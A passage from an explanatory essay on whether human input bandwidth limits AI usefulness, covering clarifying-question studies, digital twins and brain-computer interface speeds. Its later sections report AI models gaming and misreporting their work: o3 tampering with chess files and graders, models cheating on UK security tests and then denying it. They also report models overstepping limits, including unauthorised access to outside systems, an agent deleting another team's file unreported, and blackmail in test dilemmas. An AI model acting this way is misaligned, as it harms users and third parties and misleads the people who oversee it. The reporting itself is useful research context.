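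These participants had the photograph in front of them throughout. Their first prompts had a median length of 74 words but still left out details that the assistant could usefully ask for. Perhaps typing more seemed too much trouble, which would support the idea that bandwidth is a bottleneck, or perhaps they didn't realise which details the assistant needed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

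### Software from half a request

Software offers a harder test, because a program either works or doesn't. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a language model that played the client and had the complete requirements. The agent then wrote the software without further help, and succeeded only if the program passed every test.

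Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, ran a similar experiment with 250 reports of software problems from which a language model had removed information. The same agent tried to fix each problem using answers to questions asked by either GPT-5 or a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to ask questions. The table shows the agents' success rates in both studies.

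| Agent and source of questions | No questions | With questions | Complete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, freelance jobs, own questions | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, freelance jobs, own questions | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Seed OSS 36B, software problems, GPT-5's questions | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| Seed OSS 36B, software problems, trained model's questions | 22% | 37% | 42% |

Asking questions recovered between half and three-quarters of the loss caused by missing information. The strongest agent in the freelance study, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 per cent of the jobs when it could ask questions.

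Agents fell short partly because they stopped asking too soon. The freelance study set no limit on questions, but the agents stopped, on average, after the client had fully stated only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could work out some of the rest from the files they had. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem. When the client had fully stated a requirement, agents later described it wrongly 3 to 6 per cent of the time and incompletely another 2 to 15 per cent. The trained picture assistant also stopped too early when it could decide when to stop, so it recovered fewer of the missing details.

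Slow human output can't explain these failures, because the client was a language model that could produce pages of requirements in seconds. It withheld requirements only because it was instructed to answer what the agent asked. Giving the agent every requirement at the start raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success from 49 to 75 per cent. A client with a fast enough channel could do this, but only if they had the full list ready. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came up later, some perhaps because the client hadn't thought of them before.

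Agents also ask questions that the user can't answer. GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions about each software problem, but only about 37 per cent were about information missing from the short report and present in the full one, so roughly three questions per problem were wasted. The trained model asked 3.0 questions, of which about two were wasted, and the agent did just as well. It asked more often for error messages or a screenshot of the fault, which users can easily supply, and less often for steps to reproduce the fault. With a version trained without a reward for questions that users could answer, the agent's success rate fell to 24 per cent, barely better than with no questions. Bad questions may therefore do harm beyond wasting the user's time, perhaps by filling the agent's instructions with irrelevant material.

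An agent can avoid some questions by looking for the answer first. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues compared several earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking its four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked six straight away, including some it could have answered from the code, and got only slightly more information. The models almost never asked questions unless explicitly told to. The agents in the freelance study were also told to ask, so neither study shows that agents ask on their own initiative.

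### Two hours of interview

An AI can also ask fewer questions if it learns about the person in advance. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults aloud for two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for money. Language models then tried to predict each person's answers to held-back questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The results are from the paper's November 2026 revision.

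| What the AI had | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Self-reports, after training on other participants | 75.2% |
| *The person's own answers two weeks apart* | *79.5%* |

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported in its account of the original version that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own. By the same measure, a simulation given only demographic attributes scores 76 per cent (60.4/79.5), so most of the 85 per cent doesn't depend on the interview.

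The gains shrink as the data grow. Adding either an interview or a set of survey answers to demographics improves prediction accuracy by about nine points, but adding both improves it by only 12. Judging by these figures, a faster channel that let people tell an AI twice as much about themselves in the same two hours would probably improve its predictions by a few points. Training a model on other participants' answers added about two more points without requiring anything further from the person it was predicting.

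The last row of the table can also represent an AI that asked the person each question two weeks earlier. That AI would be right more often than one that had a two-hour interview and a set of survey answers. General knowledge of a person is useful because it helps answer thousands of questions that nobody has time to ask, but when one answer matters a lot, the AI should ask for it.

A *digital twin*, a simulation meant to answer as a particular person would, can gain even less from personal data. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins were 74.8 per cent accurate with extensive data about the person, 74.6 per cent with demographics alone, and 73.4 per cent with no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9 per cent.

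The full data improved the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own, although the correlation remained modest. Accuracy and correlation can diverge because accuracy rewards typical answers. If nearly everyone rates a wine at three, four or five out of seven, a twin that always guesses four is rarely off by more than one point, but its guesses don't show who would enjoy the wine most. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. That would be a serious weakness in an assistant, since customers who want something unusual have the most to gain from one that knows them.

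What the AI is asked to predict probably matters too. Park and colleagues found clear gains in predicting people's attitudes and personality, but none in predicting what they did in the economic games. The simulated people played more rationally than the real ones. Someone who spends two hours describing their life and opinions may reveal little about how they would split ten dollars with a stranger.

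### Is the model or the person the limit?

People contradict themselves, so no AI can predict all their answers. A simulation could still be right more than 79.5 per cent of the time, because that figure compares two of a person's answers and so counts the wavering in both. Suppose every question has two options and people are equally consistent on all of them. The formula used earlier for two raters then implies that they give their usual answer about 88 per cent of the time, so an AI that knew everyone's usual answers would be right that often.

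That is the most favourable case. At the other extreme, people might always give the same answer to 59 per cent of the questions and toss a coin on the other 41 per cent. They would still agree with themselves 79.5 per cent of the time, but the AI could not predict their answers more accurately than that. Under these simple assumptions, the ceiling is between 80 and 88 per cent, and the best simulation is 4 to 13 points below it. So people's inconsistency accounts for between just under half and about four-fifths of the remaining errors, and better models or better data could still remove some of the rest.

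More data about a person won't help the AI predict choices that could go either way. If the woman would choose the garden restaurant one day and the hotel the next, the AI can pick either without asking her, unless something has changed that would give her a reason to prefer one.

### When the answer doesn't exist yet

All the simulated users in these experiments had a complete and fixed specification. Real clients change their minds, and when clients did so in the Upwork conversations, the researchers kept only the final version of the requirement. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) cites large studies of real coding sessions in which most tasks began with incomplete requirements. It argues that merely hiding details from the agent makes its job too easy, because in real work the agent also has to revise what it has built as new instructions arrive.

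In the freelance study, success rates fell when agents could keep asking questions while they wrote the software, from 49 to 26 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39 to 13 per cent for GLM-5.3 Flash. The researchers suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The simulated client had nothing to learn from seeing an early version, so the experiment included the drawbacks of asking later but left out one of its main benefits. The result might be different with a real client who finds out what they want by reacting to drafts.

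Real users are also less patient than simulated ones. Participants in the picture study could answer up to 15 questions and earn a bonus for good results, but they typically answered three. An assistant that needs ten answers to get a request right will therefore often have to work without most of them, even if each takes very little time to send.

If a person has no settled preference, a question may create one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested for this by comparing how often people approved each test example after answering GPT-4's questions and after writing a prompt. The similar rates are reassuring, but averages can hide people whose preferences shifted in opposite directions, and writing a prompt may shape preferences too.

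Questions with the highest expected information gain could be especially prone to this. If the AI thinks the woman is equally likely to want more or fewer than 15 guests, her answer to "More than 15?" provides a full bit of information. But the question also gives her a number from the middle of the range she would accept, which could influence her answer as the social security numbers did in the keyboard experiment. "How many people would you like to invite?" doesn't suggest a number, but it takes more thought to answer and helps her less if she has no idea.

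## Would a brain interface carry wishes that words leave out?

An AI that asks "More than 15?" may influence the answer by asking. A brain interface might avoid this by reading the woman's reaction to a large party, which is one way to understand OpenAI's hope for a more direct way to express intent. Present brain-computer interfaces only work out which movement or word a person is already trying to produce.

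### What present devices decode

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. To move a cursor, he imagines moving his right hand. At first he made sounds when he tried to speak. Later he only mouthed the words, which he found less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50.

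Other devices decode attempted finger movements. Mass General Brigham reports on two paralysed people who typed by trying to raise, lower or curl the finger assigned to each letter. One reached 22 words per minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words.

Inner speech, in which people say words to themselves without trying to move, is harder to decode. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) found that it produces brain activity similar to that of attempted speech, and decoded imagined sentences with up to 74 per cent accuracy. They could also decode some words that people had not meant to send, such as numbers they were counting silently. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink has since demonstrated an implant that speaks a patient's imagined words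 in the voice the patient had before the illness.

All these devices start from words the person has already found or a target they have already picked. The woman's worry about her father and the stairs would reach the AI only if she tried to say it, or at least said it to herself.

The amount of data an implant records gives a very different impression. If it samples 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second and stores each sample in ten bits, it records

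1,024 × 20,000 × 10 ≈ 205 million bits per second.

Nearly all of that data is noise, repetition, or activity unrelated to the message. Neuralink's best rate for cursor control is 11.32 bits per second, so an implant like this would record about 18 million bits for every bit of intended choice. Calling it a megabit device would confuse how fast it records with how fast its user communicates.

Decoding the recording also takes a good deal of guesswork. When the man with ALS repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right. In daily use, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as correct immediately and corrected another 13 per cent himself. He marked 26 per cent as mostly correct, which leaves about 8 per cent wrong. One wrong sentence included "the premium waters for the anna doll". His own sentences were sometimes very long, and Card and colleagues found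 that accuracy also varied with fatigue and topic. A decoder that favours likely words will presumably do worst on unlikely ones, such as those in an unusual request.

### Rates in late 2026

Neuralink measures cursor control by having people click a target square in a grid. Under the usual formula, each correct click on a grid of N squares counts for log₂(N − 1) bits, and each wrong click cancels a correct one. With 900 squares, a click is worth about 9.8 bits, so 11.32 bits per second means slightly more than one correct click a second. The computer picks the target, so the score measures how fast people can carry out a choice made for them, like the typist copying a manuscript.

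Devices that need no surgery are far slower. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested a headband on 48 people without disabilities. They calculated the rate as

log₂(d/w + 1) / t,

where d is the distance to the target, w is a width based on how widely the clicks scatter, and t is the time taken. If d is seven times w, a movement is worth three bits. At the average rates they measured, it would take about half a second with a mouse and seven to nine seconds with the headband.

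The headband picks up mostly muscle and eye signals, with only a small contribution from the brain. Participants clicked by tensing their jaws. They had trained with it for only about an hour, after years of using a mouse, so practice would probably narrow the gap. But Pino and colleagues cite rates of 0.12 to 0.82 bits per second for earlier non-implanted systems, well below the rate for a mouse.

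The table compares these devices with ordinary ways of communicating. Rates for words assume one bit per character and ignore errors.

| Device or method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Headband, pointing | – | 0.35–0.43 |
| Implant, typing by attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
| Card and colleagues' implant, cursor | – | 2.9 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Card and colleagues' implant, speech in daily use | 56 | 4.7 |
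| Mouse, in Pino and colleagues' test | – | 5.2–6.0 |
| Neuralink implant, speech | 75 | 6.3 |
| Mouse, Neuralink's engineers | – | about 10 |
| Neuralink implant, cursor | – | 11.3 |
| Narration | 160 | 13.3 |

The two mouse figures differ partly because the tests use different formulas, so small gaps in the table mean little. The Neuralink speech figure comes from IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), which reports that one participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with errors in 5.8 per cent of words. Neuralink didn't say what kind of test this was or whether the speed has lasted. The best implants now decode speech slightly faster than an average typist types and move a cursor about as fast as a mouse does, but none is faster than talking.

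### Musk's forecast

In Fridman's transcript of an August 2024 interview, Musk says that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had managed "a bit per second", twice the world record, but he almost certainly said "eight bits". Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), published three months before the interview, puts Arbaugh's rate at 8.0 bits per second. The company's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on its second participant says that Arbaugh more than doubled the previous record, which also fits the eight-bit figure. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* repeated the one-bit figure and questioned which record Musk meant, since a volunteer in a 2017 study had already reached 3.7 bits per second.

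Musk expected the rate to rise to 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps to a megabit in five years, by 2029. By January 2026 several participants had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives for ordinary mouse users. The record of 11.32 that the technology site iXBT.com reported in October came 29 months after Arbaugh's 8.0 and is 42 per cent higher. At that pace the rate doubles about every five years and reaches 100 bits per second in the early 2040s. To reach a megabit by August 2029, it would have to double every two months from now.

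Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and Neuralink's software is improving. A model trained on 50,000 hours of recordings now keeps the decoder working for weeks instead of days. The company has also shown a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target, which removes the travel time. The user still has to see the target and decide to select it, which takes most people a large fraction of a second.

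### Can an implant outrun thought?

Zheng and Meister estimate that human output is about 10 bits per second. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at roughly the same rate, and suggest that he could just use a telephone. Current implant scores fit this prediction, but they would also fit if the technology is still young and will get faster. Implants with more electrodes will provide a better test. If Zheng and Meister are right, errors will become rarer as companies add electrodes, but the rate of intended choices will level off.

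In *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, Serruya (2026) gives a biological reason to expect this. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and evolution shaped the brain to express itself through muscles, including those of speech. A decoder that reads 10,000 neurons is still reading a system built to work at that pace. He compares extra electrodes to extra USB ports, which don't make a computer's processor any faster. He accepts that recording more neurons makes decoding more accurate, and claims only that the person limits how accurate it can get.

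The analogy is helpful but doesn't settle the question, because a faster port does help a computer whose port is slower than its processor. For healthy people, the evidence from blindfolded cubers and from dictation suggests that the processor is the slower part. Serruya too has an approach to promote, since he works at a company called Neurodelphus as well as a hospital, and his paper proposes an external module that would replace lost brain tissue.

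Paradromics, which has a commercial interest because it is developing high-rate implants, argues the opposite in *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*. It repeats Angle's argument that people want to experience a task as well as complete it. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could control a robotic suit with a few spoken commands, such as an order to sip beer, and that a computer could describe a scene to a blind person. Paradromics replies that a description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it, and that people want to move for themselves rather than watch a robot do it. It also thinks that playing the piano must take far more than 10 bits per second, because the pianist reads the score, shapes the phrasing, listens and works the pedals all at once.

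Much of what the pianist does is automatic and follows from the score, so the example doesn't show how fast she can make new choices. A blind person who wants to see needs a great deal of data sent into the brain, and someone who wants to play golf needs fine control of a club, but neither is a reason to expect that people would make requests to an AI faster.

The company also advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second for its device. Live in the Future lists this as a test in sheep, so it measures how much information the hardware can collect from a brain but not how well the device conveys a person's requests.

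### People for whom the channel is the bottleneck

For someone who can't speak or type, expressing a wish may be by far the hardest of the four steps. The request for a week in Lisbon, about 60 bits, would take well over two minutes at the headband's best average rate. The man in Card and colleagues' study could say it in 13 seconds. A 700-word prompt like the one the programmer dictated would take over two hours with the headband and under 13 minutes with the implant. Few people would spend two hours on a prompt, so users of a slow device would have to leave conditions out.

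In nearly two years, the man used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated almost two million words. He talked to his family, sent emails, and kept a full-time job. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had chosen her own words in a phone call with her grandchildren. Arbaugh used to operate a tablet with a mouth-held stick that a carer had to put in place and that kept him from speaking. These are large gains in what people can ask for, and they don't depend on exceeding normal human speed.

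Even so, the man with ALS didn't talk most of the time. At 56 words per minute, two million words take about 580 hours, or 15 per cent of the time the system was running. On the days he used it, he averaged about a quarter of a bit per second over the full 24 hours. He was also listening, reading, working with the cursor and resting, so this average doesn't show that his channel was fast enough, only that people who can talk at a reasonable speed have other things to do besides sending messages.

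Implants also can't help everyone who has lost speech. Serruya describes a surgeon whose stroke destroyed much of the brain tissue he used for language. The man hopes to talk easily to his wife and children again. Current speech implants record from tissue that still forms the intended words, and his no longer does.

For a healthy person who types 51 words per minute, Neuralink's 75 would be about 47 per cent faster. Talking is faster still and requires no surgery. An implant would have to offer something other than speed, such as access to wishes the person hasn't expressed.

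### Reading preferences without asking

Some experiments have tried to predict people's choices from brain activity recorded when they hadn't been asked to choose anything. In *Choice from Non-Choice* (2011), Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at consumer goods one at a time. Activity in two regions linked to reward predicted which goods the same people later chose outside the scanner.

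Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Machines learn neuromarketing*, compared such signals with what people say. Participants watched commercials for six food products while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. They then filled in a questionnaire about the products before choosing between pairs of them. Using both the recordings and the questionnaires, a computer could tell people's most preferred product from their least preferred 68.5 per cent of the time, 4.07 percentage points more than with the questionnaires alone.

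An accuracy of 68.5 per cent corresponds to about 0.10 bits by the formula used earlier for raters, compared with 0.06 for the questionnaires. The recordings therefore added about 0.04 bits per pair, and these were the easiest pairs to tell apart. A person who points to the product they prefer can convey up to a full bit in a second or two. Implants might do much better than scalp electrodes, but today's speech and cursor implants sit in movement areas, away from the regions linked to reward.

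A second approach uses the brain's reaction to mistakes. When people see something go wrong, scalp electrodes can often detect a characteristic change in brain activity, called an *error-related potential*, within about half a second. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used this signal to train a robot. Seven people made hand gestures and watched how the robot responded. The robot started with no information about what the gestures meant, and it learned the meaning of each one with no feedback except whether the person's brain had registered an error. The system detected errors with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on wrong actions and on right ones) of 90 per cent, and 91 per cent in an earlier simulated version.

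If right and wrong actions are equally common, each verdict that is 90 per cent accurate carries about 0.53 bits. That is more than the 0.36 bits or so in one human comparison of two summaries, and the person doesn't have to press anything. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) went further and used people's reactions to steer a cursor towards a target without telling them that they were influencing it.

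This is the best case for a brain interface as a source of wishes, because the person sends no message. An agent could notice that the woman winced inwardly at the third restaurant and move on. However, the gestures had simple meanings and the cursor had a definite target, so everyone knew what a correct result looked like. Zander and colleagues also found that the signal was stronger the further the cursor's movement departed from what people expected, and people don't always expect what they wish for. If the woman expects every restaurant to be too expensive, an expensive one won't surprise her, while a cheap one might produce a strong reaction.

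### When there is no wish to read

The woman hasn't decided between thirty guests and five. Suppose a device records her brain as she looks at a picture of a crowded hall and then at one of a small family dinner. It may record a stronger response to the hall, which would give the AI some information about her mood and perhaps her leanings. But she could also be responding to the flowers in the picture, or to having seen the hall first. A constructed preference forms in the brain like any other, so the recording would include the picture's influence. She may not have had an earlier preference for the question to disturb, in which case the recording couldn't reveal one.

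She also can't react to something she doesn't think of when she sees the pictures. Neither picture shows the cousins who would be offended if left out. If she thinks of them that evening, her answer may change, and the morning's recording will then be out of date, even though it was accurate when it was made.

Error signals could make matters worse. When people have no target of their own, their expectations may come from the AI's first draft. Someone who has spent ten minutes looking at plans for thirty guests would be surprised by a plan for five, and an agent that learned to avoid surprising her would stick with its first draft. No one seems to have tested this, but researchers could add brain recordings to the experiment suggested earlier, in which half the participants see the large party first. They could then compare the two groups' responses to the same third plan.

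### Which reactions should count?

A device that reads reactions will also pick up ones that people would rather not act on. Musk touched on this in his interview with Fridman, where he described the thinking part of the brain as largely serving the limbic system, which he associates with basic drives such as food and sex. He suggested that a benign AI might simply try to keep the human limbic system happy. Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering. Musk granted that some people have higher goals and said that his own is to understand the universe.

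If a smoker were trying to quit, an AI that served only his drives would give him a cigarette whenever he craved one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, described an addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. Both desires are real, and a good enough recording might detect both, but the addict identifies only with the wish not to want the drug. When he asks an AI to help him quit, he is asking it to serve that wish, so the wish is his intent and the craving is an obstacle to it.

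An AI shouldn't ignore impulses altogether, because people sometimes endorse what they think they ought to want, such as a career their parents chose. A persistent lack of enthusiasm may be better evidence of what they want. An AI that noticed it could reasonably bring it up, but should leave the decision about the job to the person.

Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes if it had to judge every reaction. Suppose the woman has 210 reactions and would want an agent to act on only ten of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the other 200 will act on nine wanted reactions and 20 unwanted ones. She would endorse fewer than a third of its actions.

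Speaking and typing usually keep passing thoughts private, because people have to make an effort to express them. Musk suggested that a slow channel may force people to distil what matters. It also gives them time to hold something back. Builders of implants have had to restore some of that protection. Kunz and colleagues found a component of brain activity that separates attempted speech from inner speech, and also tested a system that ignored inner speech until the user imagined a password. The man in Card and colleagues' study can correct decoded sentences and switch on a private mode that keeps no recording.

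An agent that reads reactions could use a similar safeguard by treating them as reasons to ask, not as instructions. Suppose the woman feels a flash of dread at her uncle's name on the guest list but believes he should come. An agent that acted on the dread would leave him out, and she would be appalled to find out at the party. The agent could instead ask whether she would like him seated at the other end of the table, and she could answer yes or no, which takes only one bit.

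## What can go wrong after the AI has understood the request?

Suppose the woman says yes, her uncle should sit at the other end of the table. The agent receives her answer without error and interprets it correctly, but it may still fail to seat him there. It may also exceed the price limit she gave it. A faster channel would not prevent either failure.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Companies train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks, scoring the results automatically and reinforcing whatever scored well. *Reward hacking* is scoring well in a way that the person who set the task would reject. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's model o3 to win at chess against an engine it could not beat. The model tampered with the game's software in 88 per cent of runs, for example by editing the file that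 stored the board, and never won a normal game.

Anyone who asks for a win at chess means a win by legal moves, and a model that can explain the rules presumably knows this, so leaving "by legal moves" out of the instruction probably didn't cause the failure.

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an AI learns an aim that produces the intended behaviour in training but not in new situations. In the standard example, an AI learns to play a platform game in which, during training, a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers move the coin, the AI often runs past it to the right-hand end. Fetching the coin and running to the right had earned the same score in training, so nobody could tell from the score which aim the AI had learned. Similarly, a booking agent might train only on requests where every suitable restaurant was well within the customer's budget. It could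 score perfectly without learning to respect price limits, and its developers would not see the fault until a customer set a tight budget.

### Cheating that the model itself disowns

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring program would time it and compare its output with the correct answer. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated, returned that, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when testers asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

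A correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that o3 was considering the user's wishes while it cheated. But METR also had OpenAI search o3's private reasoning on 2,752 earlier queries, and the flagged passages that METR read contained reasoning about how to cheat. On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged that its cheating was what the user wanted, so those cases look more like misunderstanding.

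METR also tried telling o3 to solve one task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of the 20 runs of each version. "Do not cheat" takes an average typist about three seconds to type, and sending it instantly would have made no difference. o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that mattered in the real world, although METR thinks the story was contrived enough for o3 to see through it.

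How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR caught it in only 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of research tasks, perhaps because there it could read the whole scoring program. People who took the same tests earned money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. (They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.)

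Newer models also break rules that they can state. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which models had to break into practice computer systems. It counted an action as cheating if it was outside the permitted scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The same article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, so it had evidently understood the rules.

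Some of these failures have affected real computers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in the test set-up had given them access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

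### The same instructions, very different results

If models differ widely in how often they cheat on identical tasks, the cause can't be how fast anyone typed the instructions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

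| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Given the same instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the difference comes from the models. Someone with similar tasks would prevent most of the cheating by switching to GPT-6.2 Astra, without explaining the request any further.

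The figures don't show that every model understood what the user wanted. The agent that deleted the file may have known that the other team needed it, or may never have checked. Some of the gap between models could therefore come from how well they understood the request. Gray Swan could separate misunderstanding from deliberate cheating by asking each model which shortcuts the user would reject, as METR did with o3, and then counting only the cheats it had named.

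The averages also don't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. A model that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 8 per cent, and so does a model that cheats 8 per cent of the time in each. A user could avoid giving the first model tasks like those two, but would have to check everything the second one did.

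### How far good behaviour carries over

A company can try to train the cheating away, but the improvement may appear only in situations like those in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by, for instance, blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs. The researchers trained copies of it on different sets of examples.

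| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the first training set showed an AI refusing a temptation very like those in the test, but this helped only a little. Adding the reasons for refusing helped much more. The advice conversations, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked, worked as well as a set 28 times larger. They also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test fixed the model's behaviour on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on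 separate audits, so it mostly made the problem harder to see.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which it had no tools and could only reply. The good behaviour it learned there did not carry over to its work as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools did not help with the user's request.

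These results suggest that the last step is partly a matter of communication. Training examples are also a specification, and they produced better behaviour when they gave reasons, much as stating the purpose can improve a prompt. Human typing speed was no obstacle, since Claude wrote the examples from the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit that document more closely, misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

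In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. As with the coin at the end of the level, the same examples of good behaviour were compatible with more than one aim.

Anthropic tested its own models, and most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments used older models, so the 1 per cent figure may not hold for real work. In a later Anthropic assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Bad behaviour can spread more widely. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave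 more seriously.

### Seven hours of reading

If people can't rely on an agent to act as they intend, they have to check its work, and this is the strongest case for human speed as a limit. Embiricos named review as well as typing when he called people the bottleneck. Agents have since become capable of much longer tasks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. By definition, about half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail, and outside a test there is no answer key to identify the failures.

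Suppose an agent produces 100,000 words of reports, code and notes. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for prose, reading them takes

100,000 / 240 ≈ 417 minutes,

or about seven hours, before any judgement about whether they are right. Even at the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading, 45 characters per second, it takes about three hours. Someone who reads for eight hours a day gets through some 115,000 words. If they direct a hundred agents that each write 100,000 words a day, they can read just over 1 per cent of the output.

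A faster channel from the person to the AI would hardly help. If the reviewer finds 50 faults and describes each in 20 words, typing those 1,000 words at an average speed takes 20 minutes. Sending them instantly would cut the total time by less than 5 per cent. The reviewer spends most of the day taking in what the AI sends. Musk and OpenAI say little about communication in that direction when they argue for letting people express themselves faster, and current speech and cursor implants don't improve it.

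### Reading, understanding and attention

Software developers already complain about review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers. Half said that each developer now submits at least 25 per cent more changes for review than before AI coding tools, and 45 per cent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, argues that AI writes code faster than developers can read it. He thinks this is supported by the results of an independent study by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who examined work records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

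Reading speed is probably not the main obstacle, though. Only 26 per cent of the people in Kerner's survey were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. If reading speed were the only obstacle, they would understand an AI's change as well as a colleague's of the same length. But they can ask a colleague why a line is there, and they often already know because they discussed the plan beforehand.

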